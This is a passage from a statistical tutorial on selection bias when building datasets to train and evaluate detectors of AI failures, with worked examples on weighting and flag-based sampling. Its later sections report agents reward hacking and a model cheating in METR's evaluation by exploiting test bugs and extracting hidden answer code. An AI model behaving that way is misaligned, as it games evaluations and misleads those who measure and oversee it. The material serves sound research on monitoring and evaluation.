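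For prior shift, the researchers varied the share of favourable reviews in both the training data and the test samples. For covariate shift, they held that share at 50% and changed the products under review. The table gives mean errors in percentage points.

| Method | Adjusts for prior shift | Prior shift, worst case | Same products in training and test | Trained on electronics, tested on books |
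|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | No | 74.2 | 1.4 | 10.7 |
| Probabilistic classify and count | No | 55.1 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Adjusted classify and count | Yes | 9.9 | 1.8 | 14.7 |
| Probabilistic adjusted classify and count | Yes | 7.7 | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| DyS | Yes | 7.6 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| SLD | Yes | 4.9 | 1.5 | 20.0 |

SLD was the best method under prior shift and the worst when only the products changed. In the latter case, all four adjusted methods did worse than plain counting, because they corrected for a change in class shares that had not happened.

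When the class shares and the products changed together, the errors depended on how far the products changed. With 50% favourable reviews in training and 25% in the test samples, SLD was off by 1.5 points and plain counting by 7.7 when the products stayed the same. After a complete switch from electronics to books, SLD was off by 13.3 points and plain counting by 2.9. But with 75% favourable reviews in the test samples, both methods were off by about 23 points after the same switch.

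González and colleagues also changed the mix within one class by adding or removing favourable book reviews, leaving the proportions of everything else unchanged. The adjusted methods got worse, and the researchers conclude that adjustment can do harm in such cases. Plain counting improved, but only by luck, because two errors partly cancelled. It tended to overestimate the share of favourable reviews when they became scarcer, but those that remained were mostly of electronics, which the classifier missed more often.

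These experiments used a simple word-based classifier and mostly changed class shares in steps of ten points or more, so the size of the errors won't carry over to failures at 0.2%. The same cause can still produce errors at that rate, because all these adjustments rely on the classifier behaving the same way within each class as before.

### Testing the assumption

González and colleagues say that it is difficult to verify that P(x | y) is unchanged, and that there is no general way to identify reliably which type of shift has occurred. Tasche goes further, saying that without labels from the target population one cannot know in advance whether the shift is prior shift, covariate shift or something in between. Saerens and colleagues offer a statistical test for whether the class shares have changed. In their experiment, it detected a change in all ten runs at every altered class share and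 in none of the ten runs where the share was the same. But the test assumes that P(x | y) is unchanged.

Correction is more likely to work when the team enriched the data deliberately, because it can check its own selection. All 2,000 failures had labels before the team chose 500 of them, so it can compare the kept failures with the discarded ones. If the choice was random, about 55% of each group should be agentic, or 275 of the 500 kept, give or take 20. If 350 of the kept failures are agentic, the choice was not random. The team can run the same comparison on length, date, tools called and the detector's score, or train a classifier to tell kept failures from discarded ones, which should do no better than guessing if the choice was random. These checks are possible only if someone saved the discarded examples, or at least their features.

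Checking whether the assumption still holds in a later month is harder, especially for failures. A random audit of 2,000 transcripts contains about 1,996 harmless ones, enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, but only about four failures. If the detector catches two of those four, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 7% to 93%.

The share of transcripts that the detector flags is an easier check with the same weakness. A jump from 1.1% to 3% would show that something had changed. But if recall fell from 50% to 10%, the share flagged would drop only from 1.10% to 1.02%, which is too little to notice.

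### Who found the failures?

Pure selection by label is rare in practice because someone has to find the failures before labelling them. To put trusted labels on all 2,000 failures in the example, reviewers would have to read a million transcripts. Selection by label is more realistic when an automatic check can label every output, such as a hidden test that shows whether a piece of code works, or when a team has already labelled a large random sample and keeps only part of it for training.

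A model can label far more transcripts than people can, but selecting transcripts by its labels is selection by a detector's flag unless the team accepts those labels as the trusted review. More often, a team balances the classes within a pool that a detector has already selected. The correction constant then restores only the class proportions of that pool.

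## Enrichment by features

A team that has no labels yet can enrich its dataset by choosing which kinds of transcript to review. It can oversample transcripts about a topic such as medical advice, transcripts in which the model used a certain tool, or transcripts that contain a keyword such as "password". It can also compute an embedding for each transcript (a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts), group the transcripts into clusters, and sample some clusters more heavily than others.

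All of these count as selection by features as long as no transcript's own label affected its chance of selection. Oversampling the clusters where last month's failures fell meets this condition, but picking a cluster because someone has just found a failed transcript in it doesn't quite meet it, since that transcript's own label helped to select it.

Suppose the team reviews a random 10% of the agentic transcripts from the example month and a random 1% of the chats. It reads 19,000 transcripts and finds 119 failures, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 38.

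| Type of task | Share of the month | Share of the sample | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 10% | 52.6% | 10,000 | 110 | 1.1% |
| Chats | 90% | 47.4% | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 19,000 | 119 | 0.63% |

The failure rate within each type matches the month's, because selection by features leaves P(y | x) unchanged. The overall rate is about three times the true 0.2%, because the mix of inputs has shifted:

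P(x | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x) · P(x) / P(s = 1).

The team reviewed 1.9% of all transcripts but 10% of the agentic ones, so agentic transcripts are about 5.3 times (10 / 1.9) as common in the sample as among all the month's transcripts.

Weighting each agentic transcript by 10 and each chat by 100 corrects the overall rate. The weighted failures add up to 1,100 + 900 = 2,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.2%. Because just nine failed chats account for 900 of those 2,000 failures, the estimate is hardly more precise than one from 19,000 random transcripts. But the team gets three times as many failures to study and a much better estimate of the agentic failure rate.

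### Using the label correction by mistake

A team that knows the true failure rate is 0.2% and sees 0.63% in its dataset may wrongly apply the correction for selection by label, which multiplies the odds of failure by 0.32 for every transcript. This cuts the agentic failure rate from 1.1%, which was correct, to about 0.35%, and the chat failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.03%.

Averaging the conditional failure rates over the month's mix of inputs can reveal the mistake, because correct rates average to the overall failure rate. The uncorrected rates do, since 10% of 1.1% plus 90% of 0.1% is 0.2%. The "corrected" rates average 0.06%, although the team used 0.2% in the calculation. This check needs a good independent estimate of the overall rate. Four failures in an audit of 2,000 random transcripts aren't enough to distinguish 0.06% from 0.2%.

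### Evaluation

An evaluation result is an average over all inputs, so it must be calculated with the weights whenever selection has changed the mix. Selection by features changes recall, for example, although selection by label does not. Suppose the detector catches 40% of agentic failures and 62% of chat failures, for an overall recall of 50%. Agentic failures are over-represented in the sample, so the detector catches about 50 of the 119 failures there, or 42%. Weighting brings the figure back to 50%.

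The same problem affects the choice between models. Suppose classifier A misclassifies 2% of agentic transcripts and 1.5% of chats, while classifier B misclassifies 1% and 2%. B has the lower error rate on the reviewed sample (1.5% against 1.8%), but A has the lower rate over the whole month (1.6% against 1.9%).

Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, does not help by itself, because the held-out part has the same distorted mix. Kimura and Hino describe the remedy, importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the loss on each held-out example by that example's weight. With the correct weights, this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error in the target population. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates were consistently too low, so the theoretical guarantee does not always hold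 in practice.

### Local and global learners

Training is different because a classifier learns P(y | x), which this selection doesn't change. A learning method needs no weights if its output, given enough data, depends only on P(y | x). Zadrozny calls such methods *local*, and calls a method *global* if its output also depends on P(x).

She counts logistic regression as local because it models P(y | x) directly. Naive Bayes is global because treating the features as independent produces errors that depend on the mix of inputs. Decision trees choose splits using one feature at a time, and the failure rate given a single feature can change even when the rate given all the features does not. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Its soft-margin version allows some errors and sums a penalty for each, so regions of the input space with more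 examples have more influence on the boundary.

Zadrozny tested this on Adult, a public set of census records. She made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. She drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples at each of several sizes and measured the error on the ordinary test set.

| Learner | Predicted type | Result with biased samples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | The gap to unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew |
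| Naive Bayes | Global | The error rose as the samples grew |
| C4.5 (a decision tree) | Global | It performed very well |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | Global | The error fell, but the gap to unbiased samples did not |

The naive Bayes result is worrying because collecting more data in the same way made the classifier worse. C4.5 did surprisingly well, and Zadrozny suggests this is because the class proportions at the tree's leaves are still right, even though the selection distorts its choice of splits.

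Zadrozny later helped Fan, Davidson and colleagues revise the scheme in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that no learner is local or global in itself, because the category depends on whether the set of models it can produce includes the true relation for the dataset at hand. In their artificial data, one group of features determined the label and another feature determined selection, and selection bias affected neither naive Bayes nor decision trees.

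Their evidence that logistic regression can suffer is weaker. They trained classifiers on earlier posts to tell newsgroups apart, tested them on later posts, and compared the errors with those from randomly shuffled posts. The decision tree's error in telling Middle East posts from gun posts rose from 10.5% with shuffled posts to 20.3% with later ones. Logistic regression's error rose by at most 0.3 percentage points on any of the six newsgroup pairs and fell slightly on four. The class shares stayed equal over time, and the researchers infer from this that only the mix of inputs changed. That doesn't follow, since what a word indicates about the label can change while the class shares stay the same.

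### When the model cannot fit the truth

The statistical result behind this revision comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). With plentiful data, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best choice if the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation. If it cannot, the best weights are the ratio P(x) / P(x | s = 1).

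A small example shows what the weights do. A team codes transcripts as short (0), medium (1) or long (2), with true failure rates of 1%, 2% and 9%. The target population is 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long, but the team reviews equal numbers of each. It then fits a straight line to the failure rate by least squares, although the true relation is curved.

| Length | True rate | Line without weights | Line with weights |
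|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Medium | 2% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Long | 9% | 8% | 6.6% |

Neither line is right, but the weighted one is closer for short and medium transcripts, which make up 90% of the target, and further off for long ones. A model with a separate rate for each length would give 1%, 2% and 9% with or without weights.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that the true model has the highest expected log-likelihood over any mix of inputs. Log-likelihood measures how well a model's probabilities fit the outcomes. Its expected value is highest for the true model at every value of x, so its average over any mix of x values is also highest for the true model.

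Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, took this further. They proved that in a correctly specified model no method of any kind beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Apart from constants and logarithms, its excess loss on the target is at most

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labelled examples, and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much an average example from the sample and from the target reveals about the model's parameters. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is large when the target puts weight on aspects of the relation that the sample does little to pin down. For some misspecified models, they found weighted maximum likelihood to be optimal instead.

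How often are real models correctly specified? Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are so expressive that they come close. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, accept that extra capacity helps, but point out that a flexible model can still miss the truth, for instance if it can only produce smooth functions and the true one has a jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, and showed that without weights it then converges to the best approximation for the training mix instead of the target mix. (In deep networks, the effect of weights can fade as training goes on.)

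Theory doesn't determine whether a monitor trained on enriched transcripts should use weights. A team can train one version with weights and one without, and compare them on weighted held-out data. Shimodaira found that at moderate sample sizes the best choice lies between full weights and none, so versions with intermediate weights are worth including.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled data

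If nobody recorded the sampling rates, the team can often recover them by comparing its reviewed sample with unlabelled transcripts from the same month. When selection depends only on features, the team needs no further labels to do this.

When there are only a few discrete kinds of input, counting is enough to estimate the selection probability for each. The logs hold 100,000 agentic transcripts and the sample holds 10,000 of them, so the selection probability for agentic transcripts was about 10%. Real transcripts differ in many features at once, so exact matches are rare. Most methods estimate the ratio of P(x) to P(x | s = 1) directly. As *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains, estimating the two densities separately and dividing tends to do poorly because densities are hard to estimate.

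Zadrozny's approach uses a model to predict which examples were selected. A common variant trains a classifier to distinguish the reviewed sample from an equal number of random unlabelled transcripts. With 19,000 transcripts in each set, the random set contains about 1,900 agentic transcripts and 17,100 chats, while the reviewed sample contains 10,000 agentic transcripts and 9,000 chats. The odds that a transcript came from the random set are 1,900 / 10,000 = 0.19 if it is agentic and 17,100 / 9,000 = 1.9 if it is a chat. These odds are the weights P(x) / P(x | s = 1). Weighting the 119 failures by them gives 38 in 19,000, or 0.2%. Like the label correction, this method works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

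Kernel mean matching skips the classifier. It picks weights γ that make the weighted average of the sample's features equal the average in the unlabelled data, by minimising

‖ (1/m) Σ γᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖,

where the m examples xᵢ come from the sample, the n examples x′ⱼ come from the unlabelled data, and Φ turns each input into a list of features. An upper limit applies to each weight, and the weights must average about 1. If Φ records only the type of task, the answer is again 0.19 and 1.9. Kimura and Hino note that matching a finite number of averages need not give the true ratio, which is why the method uses a kernel, a similarity function that stands in for an unlimited list of features. They also warn that the accuracy of these estimates drops sharply when the sample and target are far apart, and heavy enrichment pushes them apart on purpose.

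Cortes and colleagues worked out how much errors in the weights can harm a trained model. They call a learning method distributionally stable if

|loss with weights W − loss with weights W′| ≤ β · d(W, W′)

on every example, where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and β is a constant. The extra error from using estimated weights is then at most β times their distance from the true ones. If the team estimates selection probabilities by counting, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n₀, where n₀ is how often the rarest kind of input in the sample occurs in the unlabelled data. It also grows with the square of the largest weight. Rare inputs therefore limit the accuracy. If a kind of input occurs 25 times in the logs and the team reviewed five of these, the estimated probability is 20% with a standard error of eight points, and moving one standard error either way puts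 the weight anywhere from 3.6 to 8.3.

They also compared methods on nine regression datasets, using selection rules they chose because correction could improve the results substantially. Weights computed from counts within clusters reduced the error on all nine. Kernel mean matching reduced it on five and increased it on four. On California housing prices, for example, the normalised error was 0.395 without weights, 0.375 with cluster weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. Using the true selection probabilities reduced it to 0.360, and gave a lower error than the cluster weights on seven of the nine datasets.

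None of these methods can reveal whether reviewers favoured failures among transcripts with the same features. Unlabelled data contain no information about that.

### Dropping a feature after the selection

Selection by features preserves P(y | x) only if x includes the features used for selection. Suppose 80% of agentic transcripts and 10% of chats are long, and that length makes no difference to the failure rate within each type of task. The team samples by type of task as before, but keeps length as the only feature in its dataset.

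| Length | Agentic in the month | Chats in the month | Failure rate in the month | Failure rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80,000 | 90,000 | 0.57% | 1.00% |
| Short | 20,000 | 810,000 | 0.12% | 0.30% |

The sample contains too many agentic transcripts at each length, so the failure rate given length has changed. Among long transcripts, the agentic share rises from 47% to 90%. If the team weights by length, it gets an overall failure rate of 0.42%, which is closer to the true rate than the raw 0.63% but still twice as high as it should be.

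Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proved when this can happen. A reduced set of features keeps the covariate-shift property for every possible change in the mix of inputs (short of inputs that the original data lacked) only if it is *sufficient*, meaning that it predicts the label as well as the full set does:

P(y | kept features) = P(y | all features).

Here the type of task is sufficient but length is not, so the team could have safely dropped length. A single yes-or-no verdict based on the features is usually not sufficient either. In one of Tasche's examples, a classifier marks a case as positive when a single continuous feature exceeds a cut-off, and no cut-off he plotted gave the right class share in the target. A detector's flag that uses information absent from x raises a related problem.

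Tasche points out that prior shift still holds after a team drops features, because if P(x | y) is the same in the dataset and the target for all the features, it is also the same for any subset of them. A team that selected by label can therefore discard features without invalidating its correction, but a team that selected by features has to be careful about which ones it discards.

Sufficiency is demanding because it covers any change in the mix. Tasche notes that sample selection can force the covariate-shift property to hold. For one known selection rule, keeping the features that the rule used is enough, even if other features also predict failure. If the team must delete the task type for privacy reasons, it can keep each transcript's selection probability instead. Weights of 10 and 100 then restore the failure rates to 0.57% for long transcripts and 0.12% for short ones.

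## Enrichment by a detector's flag

A detector's flag is more like a feature than a label, because the detector computes it from the transcript without using the reviewers' verdict. However, the flag correlates strongly with the label. In the example month, flagged transcripts fail about 90 times as often as the others, so a dataset built from flags looks as if the team had selected by label.

Suppose the team reviews a random 50% of the flagged transcripts and a random 1% of the rest. The 1% is an audit sample, which is a random sample of the outputs the detector did not flag, drawn with known probability.

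| | In the month | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,980 | 5,490 | 500 | 9.1% | 2 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 989,020 | 9,890 | 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 15,380 | 510 | 3.3% | | 2,000 |

The raw failure rate of 3.3% is more than 16 times the true rate. Applying weights of 2 and 100 recovers the month's 2,000 failures, a rate of 0.2%. Half of that total comes from the ten failures in the audit sample, so the estimate is less precise than 510 failures would suggest.

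### Why the label correction fails

Half of all failures carry a flag, so a failure's average chance of entering this dataset was 25.5%, compared with about 1.5% for a harmless transcript. The earlier example of selection by label used almost the same rates, 25% and 1.5%, and the two datasets are hard to tell apart from their totals.

| | Selected by label | Selected by flag | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
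| Failures | 500 | 510 | 2,000 |
| Harmless transcripts | 14,970 | 14,870 | 998,000 |
| Overall failure rate | 3.2% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Failure rate if flagged | 62.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Failure rate if not flagged | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A team that treats the second dataset like the first will add ln(0.0020 / 0.0343), or −2.84, to every log-odds value, where 0.0020 is the odds of failure in the month and 0.0343 is the odds in the dataset. This lowers a flagged transcript's estimated chance of failure from 9.1%, which was already right, to 0.58%, and an unflagged transcript's from 0.1% to 0.006%. The "corrected" rates imply about 120 failures in the month, although the team used the true figure of 2,000 to calculate the correction.

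The team sampled at random from the flagged transcripts and separately from the unflagged ones. Within each group, a failure had the same chance of selection as a harmless transcript, so the failure rate in each group is unchanged and needed no correction. Selection by flag distorts the quantities that selection by label preserves. Recall, for instance, is 98% in the sample instead of 50%.

### When the flag counts as a feature

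Selecting by the flag does not change the failure rate given the flag, but a new classifier trained on the dataset predicts failure from its own inputs x, which may not include the flag. Zadrozny showed that selection leaves P(y | x) unchanged if selection and label are independent given x. Tasche proved the converse, that without this independence the dataset and the population are not related by covariate shift.

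The condition holds if the new model's input includes everything in the detector's input. It holds even if the detector is a model-based judge whose verdict on the same transcript varies between runs, provided the variation is purely random.

The condition usually fails when the detector used information that the new model will not have, such as the agent's reasoning trace or the user's account history. Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to detect reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case of hacking above a random honest one, was 0.95. When they removed the agent's natural-language reasoning from the input, the AUC fell to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. The drop measures how much this detector relied on the reasoning, and a detector trained on actions alone might do better.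 If a team selects transcripts with a detector like this one and then trains a monitor on actions alone, the flag contains information about the label that the monitor's inputs lack.

The example month illustrates the problem. As before, the detector flags 40% of agentic failures and 62% of chat failures. Suppose that 5,000 of the 9,980 harmless transcripts it flags are agentic, and that the new model's only input is the type of task.

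| Type of task | Reviewed | Failures found | Rate in the sample | After the label correction | After weights of 2 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 3,670 | 227 | 6.2% | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| Chats | 11,710 | 283 | 2.4% | 0.14% | 0.1% |

Without a correction, both rates are far too high. The label correction makes the agentic rate about a third of what it should be and the chat rate about 40% too high. Only the weights give the true rates, and the team can use them only if it kept each transcript's flag, even though the new model never uses the flag.

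A team that has the flags can also fit a model that includes the flag as an input, then average the flag out:

P(y | x) = P(flagged | x) · P(y | x, flagged) + P(not flagged | x) · P(y | x, not flagged).

The logs give P(flagged | x) for all traffic, without labels. Weighting the failure rates of flagged and unflagged agentic transcripts by their shares of traffic gives 5.44% × 8.1% + 94.56% × 0.70%, which is again 1.1%.

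If the learning method cannot take weights, Zadrozny recommends rejection sampling, which means keeping each example with a probability proportional to its weight and training on the examples kept. Here, keeping every unflagged transcript and 2% of the flagged ones would leave about 20 of the 510 failures, undoing nearly all of the enrichment.

Keeping the flag alone is enough for the month in which the team did the sampling, but not for later months. Suppose the agentic share of traffic doubles from 10% to 20% in a later month and nothing else changes. That month has 3,000 failures, and the detector flags about 15,800 transcripts. Applying the old failure rates of 9.1% for flagged transcripts and 0.1% for unflagged ones to the new counts predicts only about 2,430 failures. Tasche pointed out this weakness of yes-or-no verdicts. An unflagged agentic transcript is more likely to be a failure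 than an unflagged chat, and the old rates reflect the old mix of the two. Rates calculated separately for each combination of flag and task type give the correct 3,000.

### When counts are enough and when they are not

If selection depended on the flag alone, the team can compute the weights from counts and doesn't need a stored probability for each transcript. The weight is 10,980 / 5,490 = 2 for flagged transcripts and 989,020 / 9,890 = 100 for the others.

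Review queues seldom work so simply. Suppose the reviewers read all of the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, which contain 400 failures, and a random 45% of the other 9,980 that the detector flagged. They still read about 5,490 flagged transcripts, but they find 670 failures instead of 500. Weighting each failure by 2 then gives an estimate of 1,340 flagged failures, when the month had 1,000. The correct weights are 1 for the top 1,000 and about 2.2 for the others, and the team cannot work out these weights from the flag.

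The same problem arises when two products use different thresholds, or when a transcript can reach reviewers through several queues. If one queue sends half of its transcripts to review and another independently sends a fifth, a transcript in both has a selection probability of 1 − (1/2 × 4/5), or 60%. Real datasets often combine several routes. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) used anomalous scores, keyword searches and manual review to find unprompted misbehaviour for MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, so a single yes-or-no flag could not record how these cases entered the dataset.

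Some teams let the chance of selection vary continuously with the detector's score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, which had run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views goes to content that violates a policy. In production, each item's chance on a single draw is

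p = C · (s + ε) / (the same product summed over all items),

where C is the number of views the item received that day, s is a risk score from the company's safety models, and ε is a small constant. The constant gives every eligible item some chance of selection, and items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. The estimate then divides each sampled item's contribution by p. A separate review decides whether the item violates the policy, and the score never serves as the label.

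C drops out for transcripts because they all count equally. With ε = 0.01, a transcript that scores 0.9 would be about 83 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.001. Counts of flagged and unflagged transcripts would not be enough to recover those two probabilities.

To draw a fixed number m of different items, Dobi and colleagues give each item a random key,

key = −ln(U) / w,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and w is the numerator of the formula for p. They keep the m items with the smallest keys. High-risk items tend to get small keys, but any item can get one. The system also saves the largest key that made the cut, τ, because an item's selection probability is then approximately 1 − exp(−wτ).

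*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares several designs for estimating a classifier's error rate. Stratified sampling divides the data into groups and samples at random within each, so the group sizes are enough to compute the weights. Importance sampling picks examples according to a score, so it requires recording each example's selection probability. The paper's own method samples each group in proportion to its size and uses scores to choose examples within it.

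On MNIST handwritten digits, with 100 labels and a true error rate of 1%, combining scores with groups cut the mean squared error to a ninth of that of random sampling, while groups alone brought no gain. On breast cancer records with 50 labels, the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, but score-based sampling alone was slightly worse. On a smaller set of digits, though, scores alone beat the combination. Recording individual probabilities can be well worthwhile when the score is good, but sampling by a poor score can reduce precision.

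### Selecting by flag and then by label

Many training sets go through two selections. Suppose the team decides that the 510 failures among its 15,380 reviewed transcripts are too few beside the 14,870 harmless ones, so it keeps every failure and a random tenth of the harmless transcripts. A transcript's overall probability of selection is the product of its probabilities at the two stages.

| | Chance of review | Chance of being kept | Selection probability | Weight | Number kept | Weighted number |
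|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged harmless | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/20 | 20 | 499 | 9,980 |
| Unflagged failures | 1/100 | 1 | 1/100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged harmless | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 988 | 988,000 |

The weighted numbers match the month's, apart from rounding. Neither stage's correction works by itself. Weighting only by flag gives a failure rate of 2.0%. Applying the label correction with the month's failure rate gives a flagged transcript a 0.58% chance of failure, the same wrong answer as before.

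A constant can still correct a classifier's scores if the flag is among its inputs or is a function of them. The selection probability is then a product of one factor that depends on the features and one that depends on the label:

P(s = 1 | x, y) = a(x) · b(y).

Bayes' rule gives

odds in the dataset = [b(1) / b(0)] · odds in the target population,

because a(x) is the same for a failure and a harmless transcript with the same features. The team therefore has to undo only the second stage, by adding ln(0.1 / 1), or −2.30, to the log-odds. Among flagged transcripts in the final dataset, 500 of 999 are failures, and the correction takes this 50% back to 9.1%. Among unflagged transcripts, it takes 1.0% back to 0.1%.

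Tasche studies shifts with this product form under the name *factorizable joint shift*, which includes prior shift and covariate shift as special cases. His version of the correction starts from class shares and adds a further constant:

log-odds in the target population = log-odds in the dataset + class-share correction + ln ρ.

In the example, the class-share correction is −5.14 and ln ρ is 2.84, which add up to −2.30. Adding ln ρ cancels the part of the class-share correction that wrongly adjusts for selection by flag.

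A team that has lost the second-stage rates can still find ρ if it knows both the month's failure rate and its mix of inputs. For two classes, Tasche proves that only one value of ρ fits, provided the features carry some information about the label. But if the failure rate is also unknown, unlabelled data are not enough to determine ρ. For example, multiplying the dataset's odds by 1/10 implies a failure rate of 0.2% for the month, and multiplying by 1/20 implies 0.1%. Both rates are consistent with the number of transcripts the detector flagged.

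Tasche mentions setting ρ to 1 as a natural choice, which amounts to assuming prior shift. Under that assumption, the final dataset suggests that the detector flags 98% of failures and 34% of harmless transcripts, but it flagged only 1.1% of the month's traffic. The formula that infers the failure rate from the share flagged then returns −50%, which is impossible.

The product form also fails if the second stage treats flagged and unflagged transcripts differently. If the team had kept a tenth of the flagged harmless transcripts and a hundredth of the unflagged harmless ones, it would have to add −2.30 to the log-odds for flagged transcripts and −4.61 for unflagged ones. Weights based on each transcript's selection probability work in either case.

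### Risk strata in a translation study

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) provides real figures for this kind of sampling. Metzger had three language models each translate 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. He ranked the 46,479 translations by a preliminary risk score that combined the rarity of the source text with the translation's distance from the source and from the other models' translations. Obvious breakdowns, such as copying out the Pali, went to the top of the ranking. He then took all 500 translations in the riskiest stratum and 500 from each of five lower strata. The last two columns here are calculated from his figures.

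| Risk stratum | Translations | Sampled | Major error rate | Weight | Estimated major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 1.0 | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 17.6 | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 18.6 | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 18.6 | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 18.6 | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 18.6 | 167 |

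The sample contained 207 major errors, a raw rate of 6.9%. After weighting, the estimated rate for all translations is 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.5%. The top 500 contained two-thirds of the major errors in the sample but account for about a tenth of the estimated total.

The label correction would fail on these data too. Scaling the odds to bring 6.9% down to 2.9% would cut the error rate in the top stratum from 28% to about 14%. Metzger had labels for every translation in that stratum, so the 28% comes from a complete count and has no sampling bias to correct.

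Metzger could base his weights on stratum sizes because he divided a continuous score into strata and gave translations in the same stratum about the same chance of selection. He also balanced the sample by translator and by rarity of the source "where possible", so the weights are exact only if those draws were proportional.

The labels are a weaker point than the weights. They came from a panel of three language models, at least two of which had to vote for a major error. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations himself as a check. Of the 117 that the panel had called major errors, he agreed on 85, rated 26 as minor and considered six valid. The panel missed only six of the 91 that he rated as major. These figures suggest that 2.9% is somewhat too high, but they don't show by how much, because the 500 were also an enriched sample, which he chose partly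 by the panel's verdicts and another detector's scores.

Labelling errors matter more when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = r · θ + f · (1 − θ),

where θ is the true rate, r is the share of real violations that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly marks as violations. If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false.

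In the example month, a labeller that recognised every failure but wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless transcripts as failures would add about ten false failures to the ten real ones in the audit sample. Each would have a weight of 100, so the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. Among flagged transcripts, the same labeller would make about five such errors, adding only ten failures to the weighted total. Careful second readings are therefore most useful for failures found in the audit sample. Dobi and colleagues similarly send the positive labels that most influence an estimate to experts when it jumps unexpectedly. They also estimate r and f on a subsample drawn with the same known probabilities, because a convenience sample can give the wrong error rates.

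### Discarding flagged runs

Researchers can also use a flag to remove examples from a dataset. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result depended on how METR treated the runs it had flagged as cheating.

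| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting flagged runs as failures or successes keeps every run and changes only the labels. Discarding them is selection by flag, with a selection probability of zero for flagged runs. This violates positivity, so no weighting can correct for it.

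Discarding runs flagged as cheating can give a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds honestly, if cheating is unrelated to whether it would otherwise have solved the task. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times and cheats in six. If it can solve the task honestly half the time and cheats at random, about two of the other four runs will succeed. Discarding then gives the correct 50%, while counting cheating as failure gives 20%. But if the model cheats whenever it is stuck, and only then, the other four runs all succeed. Discarding then gives 100%, while counting cheating as failure gives the correct 40%. It is impossible to tell from the recorded outcomes alone which case applies, because nobody observes how a run would have gone without the cheating.

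Discarding runs also changes the mix of tasks. Weighting can restore the mix if every task has some runs left, but METR found that several informative long tasks had none. The estimate of 71 hours therefore depends on extrapolation from other tasks, which is partly why its interval is so wide.

The detector's definition of cheating also affects which runs it flags. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a coding task in which agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is really cheating. If flagged runs are discarded, that decision determines whether these runs stay in the dataset.

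METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

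## When flagged failures stand in for all failures

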